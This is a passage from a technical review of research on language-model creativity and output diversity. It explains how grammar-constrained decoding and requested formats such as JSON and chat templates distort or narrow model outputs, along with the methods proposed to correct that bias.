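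In the most direct comparison, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026, *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*) gave 140 people and seven language models the same task of inventing features for ten everyday products. In one condition, each product came with a randomly chosen source of inspiration, such as a cactus for a backpack, and the new feature had to borrow a property from it. In the other, participants identified an unmet need of the product's users and addressed it. A model then rewrote all 2,800 ideas in the same style, and a separate group of about 900 people rated them.

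People's ideas were more original when they had to use the random source. The models' ideas were more original than people's on average, but the source gave the models no overall benefit. Only the highest-rated models gained, and only when the source was remote from the product. Liu and colleagues had suggested a possible reason in advance. Models trained on text from every field may already reach most of the ideas that a random source would supply. However, having to address an unmet need is also a requirement, so the experiment compares two kinds of guidance.

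The human mechanism therefore applies only partly to models. Models do settle on typical answers, and blocking those answers can make their output more novel. But an arbitrary requirement, which was enough to help the students, often leaves a model's typical answers in place or makes its output less correct. The students' carry-over effect also has no obvious counterpart in models, because a prompt doesn't change a model's weights and the next conversation starts from the same distribution.

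### Better stories that are more alike

In all these experiments with people, judges rated one piece of work at a time. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, also measured how much the pieces resembled each other. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Then 600 other people each rated six stories without knowing that some writers had had help.

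Access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. Usefulness ratings, which covered suitability for the audience and promise as a book, rose by 3.7% with one idea and 9.0% with five. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained most, and those who had scored high gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser used embeddings to compare each story with the average of the others in its group. On a 100-point scale, similarity rose by 0.87 points when writers could see one GPT-4 idea and by 0.72 when they could see up to five. These increases are small, but the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points. The writers had stayed close to GPT-4's suggestions, which probably resembled each other. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) found that plot elements from GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 often recur when the same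 prompt is run again, while the plots of human stories rarely do. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), human annotators also judged models' stories to be more alike than people's stories written from the same prompts.

A reader who sees only six stories can't tell that a twist that seems fresh appears in dozens of others. Each story can therefore be rated more novel while the collection becomes less varied. A constraint that helps individuals could have the same effect. If every student had received the noun "frog", each rhyme might have scored well, but they would all have been about frogs.

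Testing a model's originality one answer at a time can miss how similar its answers are to each other. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) examined tests that ask for a set of words as different in meaning as possible, including the one that Doshi and Hauser gave their writers. None significantly predicted how varied a model's answers would be when it received the same open-ended prompt repeatedly.

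Raters also can't tell whether a model adapted its story from one in its training data that they haven't read. Detecting this requires comparing the story with the training data, which the developers of many popular models don't publish.

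## Grammar-constrained decoding and the bias it introduces

GPT-4 often broke a ban stated only in its prompt. Grammar-constrained decoding makes forbidden outputs impossible, but because it blocks tokens one at a time, it also changes the relative probabilities of the allowed outputs. An output that the model would almost never have written can become the most common one.

### From a grammar to a mask

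The software first converts the grammar into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them as each character arrives. For example, a simplified grammar for web colour codes requires a # followed by three or six digits (the letters a to f also count as digits). Its automaton needs a state for the start, one for each number of digits so far, from zero to six, and one for invalid text. It accepts a text that ends after three or six digits. A state is live if some continuation leads from it to an accepted text, and dead if none does. The four-digit state is live because two more digits complete the code, but a seventh digit leads to the invalid state, which is dead.

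Tokens often contain several characters, so the software works out in advance where each token leads from each state, as Luan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation*. From the four-digit state, the token "ff" completes the code and the token "fff" leads to the dead state. Generation then repeats the same steps:

1. The model computes a probability for every token.
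2. The software sets the probability of each token that leads to a dead state to zero. This is called masking.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again (renormalisation), and draws a token.
4. It looks up the state that this token leads to.

The special token that ends a text is allowed only in an accepting state.

An automaton with a fixed number of states can't check that brackets match when they can be nested to any depth. Programming languages and JSON, a common data format, therefore need a context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to themselves and one another. *XGrammar-2* (2026), which presents a program for enforcing such grammars, describes the same masking step. The automaton only needs an added stack to record which brackets are still open.

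Masking guarantees that the text so far can still become valid, but not that it can do so within the length limit. A model writing JSON could keep opening brackets until it ran out of tokens. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 tokens to write function calls, the structured requests that a model sends to other software. With ordinary masking, about 95% of the JSON outputs were valid. A stricter mask, which blocks any token from which no valid text fits into the remaining length, raised this to 100%. Compared with unconstrained generation, ordinary masking was 8% slower and the stricter mask was 10% slower.

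### The cost of each step

Let α be the total probability that the model gives to valid tokens at some step. Masking removes the rest, and renormalisation divides each valid token's probability by α, so every valid token becomes 1/α times as likely as before. The step's KL divergence is log₂(1/α), the same formula as for removing whole texts, so it costs 1 bit if half of the probability survives the mask. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* shows that these costs add up over a text. A complete valid text x, with original probability p(x), ends up with the probability

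p(x) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T)

where the α values are those along its own path. The exact conditional distribution divides every valid text's probability by the same number, but under masking the divisor can differ from text to text, and this changes their relative odds.

A grammar can rule out most of the model's probability without distorting the odds between valid outputs. Suppose every valid output has to start with a curly bracket, and the model gives that bracket a probability of 1%. Forcing the bracket rules out the other 99%, which corresponds to a surprisal of 6.6 bits, but it affects every valid output equally, so the odds between them stay the same. The decoder can also make its most damaging choice at a step where the grammar rules out nothing.

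### A worked example

Suppose every text has two tokens, and the first is either A or B, each with probability 0.5. After A, 90% of the model's continuations are valid, but after B, only 1% are. One of the valid texts that start with A is the correct answer, and its probability without the grammar constraint is 0.30.

Both first tokens can lead to a valid text, so the mask blocks neither of them, and the decoder picks A half of the time. Exact conditioning multiplies each token's probability by the chance that a valid text follows. This gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 for B, so it picks A with probability 0.45/0.455, or 98.9%. The complete texts then have these probabilities:

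| Text | No constraint | Masking | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (starts with A) | 30% | 33% | 66% |
| Other valid texts starting with A | 15% | 17% | 33% |
| Valid texts starting with B | 0.5% | 50% | 1.1% |
| Invalid texts | 54.5% | 0% | 0% |

Masking raises the chance of the correct answer from 30% to 33%, while exact conditioning would more than double it. A developer who only compared accuracy with and without the mask would see an improvement, but masking also badly distorts the relative odds of valid texts. The correct answer was originally 60 times as likely as a valid text starting with B, and exact conditioning preserves that ratio. Under masking, a valid text starting with B is one and a half times as likely as the correct answer.

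Masking can distort a model's distribution without reducing diversity. In this example, it makes the output more varied because it promotes texts that the model would hardly ever write. Two outputs drawn under masking start with different tokens half of the time, compared with only about 2% of the time under exact conditioning.

With a different grammar, the same bias reduces variety. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-digit binary string that starts with 1, 17 strings in all. If a model gives all 32 binary strings of that length the same probability, exact conditioning gives each valid string a probability of 1/17. Masking picks 0 as the first digit half of the time, after which only 00000 is possible, so that string has a probability of 1/2 and each of the 16 others has a probability of 1/32. If the strings counted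 as completely different, a large batch would have a Vendi score (the estimated number of distinct outputs) of 17 under exact conditioning and 8 under masking.

### The bias in real models

The grammar comes from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which tested it by asking Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string that ends with a 1. Without the grammar, about 90% of the model's strings ended with a 1, but with masking only 30% did. The model gave 0 and 1 about the same probability as the first digit, and the mask allowed both. Once the decoder had picked 0, it could only produce 00000, which ends with the wrong digit. The remaining failures started with 1 and ended with 0. A 0 in fifth place would be fine in a longer string, but this grammar forces the string to end there.

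*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical example. A programmer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, wants the rank of a matrix. The model gives a probability of 57% to `matrix_rank`, a function that this version no longer has, and 19% to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`. It gives only 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which does a different calculation. With a mask that allows only existing functions, `matrix_power` becomes the most likely output, at 58%. The mask can't block the opening `matrix`, because some valid names start that way. After `matrix_`, the model gives `rank` a probability of 99.6%, but the mask removes `rank` and most of its probability goes to `power`.

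The rule in the PyTorch case restricts a single name. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) recommends this kind of constraint for code, and distinguishes the freedom to choose a program's structure, such as its algorithm and loops, from the freedom to choose the names the program refers to. Developers can restrict names to those that exist, such as the columns of a particular database, without restricting the structure. This allows more original programs than a fixed template does, but the PyTorch case shows that restricting even one name can produce the wrong program.

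*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measures how far masking moves a model's output distribution from the exact conditional distribution. It uses total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outputs in common. For Qwen3-8B and JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs, the distance was between 0.17 and 0.68. For strings of 16 matched brackets, nested at most three deep, it was 0.996.

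The bracket result is less alarming than it looks, because the target distribution may not be worth preserving. Without a mask, Qwen3-8B would produce a valid bracket string about once in ten million attempts, so the target consists of the model's relative probabilities for strings it almost never writes. The JSON results are closer to how developers use masking, though real formats usually allow far more than 24 outputs.

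Nie and colleagues also proved that masking is exact only when all the allowed tokens at a step have the same chance of leading to a valid text. A loose grammar, which most of the model's texts already obey, therefore causes little bias. They found the same bias in speculative decoding, a common technique that speeds up generation by having a small model propose tokens and a larger one accept or reject them.

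### Correcting the odds

An unbiased decoder would weight each token by the chance that a valid text follows it. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the formula

p*(v | x) = p(v | x) × h(xv) / h(x)

where x is the text so far, v is a possible next token, and h is the probability that the model would reach a valid text if it continued without a mask. In the worked example, h is 0.9 after A, 0.01 after B and 0.455 at the start. Park and colleagues call this quantity expected future grammaticality. Masking in effect sets it to 1 for every allowed token.

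Computing h exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, and there are usually far too many. Nie and colleagues proved that for context-free grammars in general, the problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle, even if the model ignores context. They could compute h for JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid outputs, which eliminated the bias, but larger grammars need an approximation.

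#### Learning from earlier samples

Park and colleagues' method, Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures (ASAp), starts with ordinary masking and improves as it generates more texts for the same prompt. If the first sample is 00000, ASAp has recorded the model's probabilities along that path. It can then calculate that valid strings starting with 0 have a total probability of about 2 in ten billion, instead of its initial estimate of 0.45. It lowers its estimate of h, so the next sample will almost certainly start with 1. The estimates are never too low, and Park and colleagues proved that they converge to the true values.

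ASAp can converge slowly. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems with Mistral-7B. ASAp roughly halved the error in the average probability of the samples on two kinds of programming problem, but the error rose slightly on a small set of sentence-parsing problems. The effect on correctness was mixed. On one problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs compared with 12 for masking, but on another it produced 69 compared with 363. On the second problem, masking happened to be biased towards the most likely output, and ASAp was still far from its target after 2,000 samples.

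ASAp is therefore of little use to someone who needs one answer. When Özgü and colleagues limited it to 100 samples per grammar, it was further from the target than plain masking on 11 of 14 grammars. It also took 16.6 seconds per sample, compared with 3.0 for masking.

Their alternative is to learn the correction in advance. The masking software already tracks which grammatical constructions are unfinished, which partly predicts whether a valid text will follow. For each grammar, they generated 1,000 texts without a mask, labelled each as valid or invalid, and trained a small statistical model to estimate h from the software's state and the next token. The simplest version that used all this information came closer to the target than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars, and took 2.5 seconds per sample. It was faster than masking because it avoided paths that force a long completion. On database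 queries, it came closer on three of four but was slower. All of these grammars were small or had a restricted vocabulary, so the method may work less well when validity depends on a text's content as well as its grammar.

#### Going back

Li and colleagues' AdapTrack backtracks, much as a programmer deletes a wrong beginning. When the mask removes most of the probability at some step, the software recalculates the probabilities of its earlier choices. In the PyTorch case, the probability of starting with `matrix` falls from 60% to 0.55%, so the software keeps that opening about 1% of the time and otherwise goes back and picks another. AdapTrack produced up to 361% more correct completions than masking on a dataset built around renamed functions, up to 39% more on code from real projects that used the same functions, and at most 8% more on two general programming tests. These are the best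 results across several models, and they suggest that the bias does the most harm when the model's most probable output is no longer valid.

#### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo generates several partial texts, called particles, in parallel. It extends each one with a token that the mask allows and multiplies the particle's weight by α, the total probability of the allowed tokens before masking. From time to time it resamples, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low ones. In the worked example, about half of the particles start with A and half with B. At the second token, the algorithm multiplies the weights of the A particles by 0.9 and those of the B particles by 0.01, so A's share of the total weight approaches the exact value, 98.9%, as the number of particles grows. With a single particle, there is no other weight to compare, so the bias remains.

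Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) proposed this use of the method in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. They said it takes about as much computation as beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial texts. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) added checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as executing an unfinished program to see whether it raises an error. They tested the method on data-science code, database queries, goal inference and molecule design. Small open models using it outperformed models more than eight times their size. The method also needed only a tenth to a fifth as many particles as methods that apply the constraints to finished texts.

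Loula and colleagues also estimated how far each method's outputs were from the exact target, and the methods that came closest performed best. This is the most direct evidence that the bias itself lowers quality. It is weaker evidence about variety. Resampling makes copies, so several finished texts may share the same opening, and someone who wants varied outputs may have to run the whole procedure several times.

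The number of particles needed depends on how good the first guess at each token is. Dang and colleagues improved the guess with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text that lets software compute the exact chance of a valid ending. They trained it to imitate the language model, then combined it with the automaton. On function calls in JSON, their largest version was correct 70.5% of the time with four particles, while masking reached 69.7% with sixteen, but this version took 10.2 times as long per token as unconstrained generation. The smallest version took 3.1 times as long and reached 71.5% with sixteen particles.

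On database queries, the hidden Markov model did worse than masking when both used one particle (56.2% against 59.8%) and better when both used eight (69.1% against 67.2%). But with eight particles, the stricter mask alone reached 69.0% and added hardly any time. Much of the improvement there came from finishing within the length limit rather than from better odds.

Another approach is to train the model to suit the grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) applies the mask during reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty, and rewards complete texts so that the model can learn to avoid openings that lead to poor endings. This moves the extra computation from generation to training, but reinforcement learning can itself narrow a model's output, as GX-Chen and colleagues showed.

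### Writing a draft first

Correcting the probabilities doesn't help when the format leaves a model no room to work out its answer. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* describes a model that had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only a JSON object containing the answer. The correct answer is 14, but the model returned 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. Every valid output begins with the same brackets and label, so forcing those tokens didn't change the relative probabilities of the answers. The model gave 27 a higher probability than 14 at that point in the text.

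Draft-conditioned decoding first lets the model answer freely, then adds this draft to the prompt and has the model write the final output under the mask. When the draft ended in 14, the model gave 14 a probability close to 1 in the answer slot, and the formatting tokens also became more likely. The mask still guarantees the format. The draft changes the distribution that the mask acts on, but it doesn't correct the mask's bias.

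Averaged over six models and four sets of mathematics and logic problems, accuracy rose from 32.9% with masking to 43.5% with a draft. Small models gained the most. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 15% to 39% for a model with 1 billion parameters and from 86% to 95% for one with 14 billion. These figures compare two ways of enforcing a format. They do not measure how much accuracy is lost by enforcing a format instead of only requesting it, which is disputed.

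Writing the draft takes extra time, though a smaller model can do the formatting. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote drafts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that formatted them together outperformed a single 14-billion-parameter model with masking. Another way to use extra computing time is to generate several answers and take a majority vote. With masking, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 64% with one answer to 73% with thirteen, still below the 78% achieved with a single draft.

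Variety has to come mostly from the drafts, because the final output is nearly fixed once a draft is in the prompt. The grammar doesn't apply to drafts, which makes the method attractive for creative work. A story generator could write its story freely and then arrange it into the required title and paragraphs. However, none of the tests of this method measured diversity.

### How much of a grammar a model uses

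Even an unbiased decoder would only reproduce the model's own distribution within the grammar. Luan and colleagues measured how narrow that distribution can be. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, write 1,000 email addresses under a mask that allowed every valid form of address. The addresses passed through only 8 of the 43 states in the grammar's automaton (18.6%), and none used rarer forms such as a quoted name before the @ sign. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased coverage to 10 states (23.3%). For a fuller grammar of colour codes, with 1,309 states, coverage rose from 17% to 32%.

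Luan and colleagues attribute the low coverage to the model's training on ordinary text, where quoted addresses are rare. If so, removing the masking bias would not repair this loss of diversity, because these forms would also be rare in the exact conditional distribution.

Their remedy deliberately changes the odds. The software counts how often earlier outputs moved between each pair of neighbouring states. At every step, it raises the probability of valid tokens whose path includes a rarely used move, and the rarer the move, the larger the increase. A penalty for returning to the same state within one text prevents loops. Without it, the model got stuck writing colour codes such as "oklch(18.27777…" until it reached the length limit. Luan and colleagues tested the method on four grammars, generating 1,000 outputs for each:

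| Grammar | States visited, masking only | States visited, with reward | Vendi score, masking only | Vendi score, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 18.6% | 95.3% | 702 | 708 |
| Colour code | 17.0% | 62.5% | 98 | 170 |
| JSON object with a name, gender and age | 31.9% | 56.5% | 15 | 56 |
| Any text without the word "bomb" | 50.0% | 83.3% | 477 | 492 |

One measure can improve without the other. The email addresses now used nearly every part of the grammar, but their Vendi score barely changed because the earlier addresses already had different names and domains, even though nearly all were of the same type. The JSON objects had the opposite problem, as a thousand descriptions of people amounted to only about 15 distinct ones. The reward raised that to 56.

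Generation ran at 89% of its former speed on average. The effect on quality was harder to judge, because only the last grammar allows ordinary prose. For that one, Luan and colleagues measured perplexity, or how poorly another language model predicts the text. Lower values usually mean more natural writing. Perplexity rose from 55 to 138, which they call a good balance. That is far better than the roughly 55,000 produced by masking alone at a higher temperature, but a 2.5-fold increase is still large for anyone who cares how the text reads. Masking the word "bomb" also doesn't stop a model from explaining how to make one, which is what the prompt for this grammar requested.

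Unusual outputs are useful for testing software even if they look unnatural. Luan and colleagues used the email addresses to test a program that checks addresses. The tests' coverage of the program's branches (the alternative paths through its code) rose from 46% to 59%. For a program that converts colour codes, coverage rose from 78% to 83%.

This kind of reward can only encourage differences that appear in the automaton's states. If a grammar requires a title and five paragraphs, a story about a fox and a story about a heron can pass through the same states. The reward would therefore encourage varied layouts but not varied plots.

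### Random sampling in diffusion models

Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills in several positions at each step. Masking invalid tokens at each position separately doesn't work for such a model. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a grammar for decimal numbers. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a full stop is allowed in either position, but a model that fills both positions at once could produce the invalid "..".

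The method uses the automaton to handle all the positions jointly and draws a complete valid text at every step. The model then keeps some of the tokens, blanks out the rest and repeats. Each draw follows the exact conditional distribution for that step, but the distribution of finished texts may still differ from the exact one. A version that processes the positions in parallel added only 4% to the running time.

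Dang and Ermon compared greedy decoding with random sampling at a temperature of 1 on a function-calling test. Without a constraint, switching from greedy decoding to random sampling cut Dream-7B's accuracy from 63.9% to 22.3%, mainly because only 31% of the outputs followed the JSON format. With the constraint, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 69.0%. LLaDA-8B's accuracy fell less, from 59.6% to 56.6% without the constraint and from 65.6% to 63.3% with it.

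Some of the larger gains on other tasks came from rules that enforced some of the requirements for a correct answer. In the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, Dream-7B's accuracy with random sampling rose from 35% to 100%, but the automaton required each calculation to be correct and the last one to reach the target number.

These results matter for novelty because varied output usually requires random sampling, which can break the format if there is no constraint. A hard constraint limits the randomness to choices the grammar allows. However, the test rewards a single correct function call, so it doesn't show whether the outputs became more varied. A constraint also doesn't protect qualities it doesn't cover. For example, the prose that Luan and colleagues generated at a temperature of 1.5 followed the grammar but was still close to gibberish.

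## Controlled comparisons of requested and enforced formats

Developers who enforce a format nearly always ask for it in the prompt as well, so a loss of variety could come from either the request or the mask. The request changes the model's probabilities before the mask removes anything, and the mask distorts the odds between valid outputs. To separate the two effects, researchers need to give a model the same task in plain chat, with a request for the format, and with the request plus enforcement.

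### Asking for JSON

Parikh made this comparison in July 2026 with a one-word test. Thirty of its 31 prompts name a category, such as "Name a tree", and the last is "Pick a word". Parikh ran each prompt four times on each of 44 models in plain chat, then repeated the test, asking for the word in a labelled JSON field instead of on its own but not yet enforcing the format.

Mean surprisal fell from 1.80 bits to 1.58, roughly equivalent to a typical answer matching 33% of the other models' answers instead of 29%. The change was larger on "Pick a word", where "serendipity" rose from 41% of answers to 64% and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. The 41% figure for plain chat doesn't depend much on the choice of models, since "serendipity" made up 46% of answers when Parikh ran a larger edition of the test on 105 models.

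JSON mostly strengthened existing favourites. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, and fewer than 4% of the JSON answers were words that no model had given in plain chat. The three exceptions had weak favourites in plain chat. For example, the most common insect changed from "ant", with 43% of the chat answers, to "butterfly", with 60% of the JSON answers.

Surprisal, the measure of novelty here, changed more than the diversity of each model's own answers. In four attempts at a prompt, a model gave 1.7 different answers on average in plain chat and 1.6 in JSON. With JSON, the models mainly became more like one another. Providers probably do not quietly lower the temperature when a prompt mentions JSON, because each model would then have repeated itself more.

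Only six models individually changed by a statistically significant amount, all of them towards common answers. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose answers in chat were among the most unusual, fell from 2.63 bits to 1.32, while Claude Sonnet 5, whose answers were already conventional, lost only 0.05. Thirteen models' scores rose, though none significantly, and some of these models had barely changed their answers. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, kept the same favourite answer in 24 of 31 categories, and its score rose by 0.56 bits largely because the other models had converged.

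JSON output can also introduce a default answer that a model doesn't give in chat. When Parikh repeated some prompts 20 times, Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in chat but named it every time in JSON. When asked for a fruit in chat, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra both answered "mango" all 20 times. In JSON, Terra switched to "apple" every time, while Fable 5 kept "mango" in 19 of 20.

### Other formats, enforcement and controls

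Parikh repeated the test with XML, YAML and CSV, which are also data formats, and with a word in plain square brackets. The changes in surprisal below include only models that produced the requested format at least 90% of the time:

| Requested format | Change in mean surprisal, in bits | Share of "serendipity" on "Pick a word" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | – | 41% |
| JSON | −0.22 | 64% |
| XML | −0.23 | 59% |
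| YAML | −0.09 (not significant) | 65% |
| CSV | −0.09 (not significant) | 52% |
| Square brackets | +0.13 | 41% |

Models learn to answer in JSON and XML when developers train them to call other software, and Parikh thinks this post-training explains most of the effect. But all four data formats made "serendipity" more common, which suggests that the original training text also contributes. Tests of finished models can't separate these causes. Parikh has no firm explanation for why the brackets made answers more varied.

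The 90% threshold matters because a model that fails to follow a format can look original. Granite, which produced valid CSV only about 1% of the time, appeared to gain 1.49 bits in that format. Parikh also discarded replies that merely repeated the placeholder, such as "city" when the prompt asked for a city. To test significance, Parikh randomly flipped the signs of the models' changes 20,000 times and counted how often the resulting average was as large as the real one. For JSON this happened about twice per 10,000 tries. A second test, which compared categories instead of models, gave a similar result.

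Only about 0.05 of the 1.31 bits that DeepSeek-V3.2 lost would be due to the tendency of extreme scores to move closer to the average when measured again, because the scores were fairly reliable. Instruction length doesn't explain the results either, since the CSV instruction was the longest and had no reliable effect. However, Parikh used only one wording for each format, so a different JSON instruction might have a larger or smaller effect.

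In the last step, Parikh kept the JSON request and also had the provider enforce the format, which was possible for 36 of the models. These models' mean surprisal was 1.79 bits in plain chat, 1.56 with the request alone and 1.53 with both. The request therefore accounted for 0.23 bits of the loss, and enforcement for only 0.03.

This is good evidence that the mask did not cause the loss of variety in this test, but the format was very loose. Its single field accepted any word, so the mask had little to remove once a model had begun its JSON. The severe distortions in the previous section came from grammars that blocked likely continuations after some openings but not others. A format that restricts the answer itself, such as a list of permitted names, could still distort the odds. Providers also enforce formats in different ways, and some may not use a true mask.

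One-word answers are a limited measure of creativity because they involve a single choice, with no room to develop it. A model that picks more common words in JSON won't necessarily write more similar stories, since two stories can both feature a fox and differ in every other respect. But an early choice of a stock character might also lead to a stock plot, and Parikh's results can't show which happens.

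Longer answers in JSON can at least differ in wording. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, every prompt asked for uses of a plastic bottle, formatted as JSON. 99.5% of GPT 5.1's ideas were uniquely worded, while Gemma 3 27B repeated particular phrases in 64% of its outputs. But the experiment had no plain-text version, so it can't show whether either model would have been more varied without JSON.

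### Chat templates

A chat template is another format that can narrow a model's output without a mask. It is a set of markers, normally hidden from users, that software places around each message to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five small post-trained models the same instructions with and without their templates. The models wrote ten responses to each of 512 prompts in six tasks, including story completion, and 1,024 responses in each of three open-ended tasks, such as recommending a book.

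Removing the template increased diversity in 41 of the 45 comparisons of the same model on the same task. Averaged over the five models, the mean pairwise embedding distance rose from 0.25 to 0.43 on one set of five-sentence stories and from 0.38 to 0.48 on a set of longer creative-writing prompts. The exceptions included Qwen2.5-7B, whose news writing and book recommendations were slightly more varied with its template.

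Yun and colleagues then removed the template in stages. Replacing the official markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little, and plain labels for the user and the assistant still left the output less varied than a bare instruction did. The template also made the model's next-token probabilities more concentrated early in a response and weakened the effect of raising the temperature. Asking for creativity did not reliably increase variety. With a small Llama model, it raised the distance between creative-writing responses only from 0.33 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 without the template. It made travel recommendations more varied but book recommendations less varied.

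Some of the extra variety may be of little use, because the diversity scores covered both good and bad responses. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model with a template, and it solved 39% of a set of school mathematics problems with the template and 24% without it. A reward model also rated its templated answers to general questions higher. On a programming test, however, the fine-tuned model scored 16% with the template and 30% without it.

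Fine-tuning the same base model on plain instructions and then using it without a template gave the more promising result. The model solved 44% of the mathematics problems, and its creative-writing responses had a distance of 0.53, compared with 0.42 for the templated model. The loss of quality may come mostly from using a model in a format it wasn't trained on. This result comes from one small model and may not hold for the large models behind commercial chatbots.

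### The wording of a field name

A mask can also act as a request, because the model reads every token that the mask forces into its output. A JSON field name can therefore work as an instruction. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) tested this with seven models on mathematics problems. The output always had one field for reasoning and one for the answer. In one version the reasoning field was called "steps", and in the other its name was a full instruction to solve the problem step by step and show all the reasoning.

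When only the enforced field name changed, accuracy on the school problems rose from 81.3% to 89.1% for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 60.5% to 48.5% for Llama-3.2-3B. The prompt still called the field "steps", which did not match the name the software enforced. When the prompt and the enforced name both contained the instruction, Llama-3.2-3B reached 68.5%. The mismatch between prompt and enforced name may explain its earlier drop, though Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better when only the enforced name changed than when the prompt changed too.

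On a harder set of problems, most of the differences were too small to be reliable. For a small DeepSeek model, the longer name raised accuracy on the school problems by 6 points with greedy decoding but lowered it by 13 points at a temperature of 0.8. Le measured only accuracy, but a field name such as "cosy_bedtime_story" would be part of the text that the model continues, so it could also make some plots more likely. Comparisons of formats should therefore keep the field names fixed.

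### The dispute over accuracy

Researchers have argued for longer about whether formats make models less accurate. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with several ways of obtaining structured output, using models that are now old. Structured formats often reduced accuracy on reasoning tasks but sometimes improved it when a model only had to choose a category. GPT-3.5 solved 76% of the school mathematics problems in free text and 75% when the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields, but only 49% when the prompt specified them.

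Some of the losses came from the order of the fields. In a task of joining the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5's JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't help. Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with a service that guaranteed the specified fields. The model scored higher on all three reasoning tasks with this guarantee than with a request alone, which is hard to explain if masking is the main problem.

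Will Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, published in November 2024 on the blog of .txt, which develops structured-generation software. Kurt pointed out that the free-text and JSON prompts differed. One JSON prompt included an instruction to use a tool but didn't describe the tool or mention JSON. With better prompts, Llama-3-8B scored higher with enforcement than without it on all three reasoning tasks (78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%). These gains are small, and Kurt's employer had a commercial interest in the result. Kurt also restricted the answer in the letters task to exactly four letters, which gave the model more help than JSON alone would.

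In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) kept the prompt fixed and switched the mask on and off. Across six open models, asking for a format reduced accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask reduced it by a further 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. One of them, GPT-5.4 nano, did very badly with masks for formats other than JSON, often filling the answer field with a promise to solve the problem. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites another analysis that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

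Lee and colleagues also tested open-ended writing. Asking for LaTeX, a typesetting language, lowered quality scores by 5 to 16 points on five models, and removing the markup before judging made little difference. Writing in plain text first and then converting the text to LaTeX recovered most of the loss for most of the models. This is the result closest to creative work, but Lee and colleagues measured the quality of each piece, not how much the pieces resembled one another.

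### Format, validity and reasoning constraints

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, matched prompts and formats across eleven open models and distinguished three kinds of constraint. A format constraint fixes only the layout, such as a JSON object in which the answer can be any text. A validity constraint also limits the answer using information in the question, for example by requiring a whole number from 0 to 999. A reasoning constraint controls how the model works towards the answer, for example by making it begin with "Let's think step by step".

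With the prompt and format held constant, masks for layout and validity together matched or improved accuracy, with most of the improvement coming from validity. On the letters task, Llama3-8B scored 53.6% both with no mask and with a format constraint, but 71.0% when the mask required exactly four letters. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the four-letter rule restored the missing letter. Reasoning constraints had mixed effects. On competition mathematics problems, the opening phrase raised one model's score from 81.9% to 84.3% and lowered another's from 62.2% to 55.6%.

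Strict scoring accounts for some of the largest gains. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it broke the required format, even if a person could read it. Gemma2-9B scored zero on the letters task in JSON without a mask and 36% with a format constraint. Lee and colleagues tried to recover answers from badly formatted output, which leaves less for a mask to improve. Part of the disagreement between the two studies is therefore over whether a correct answer in the wrong format counts as a success. It arguably should in a study of reasoning, though not when the software that needs the answer can't read it.

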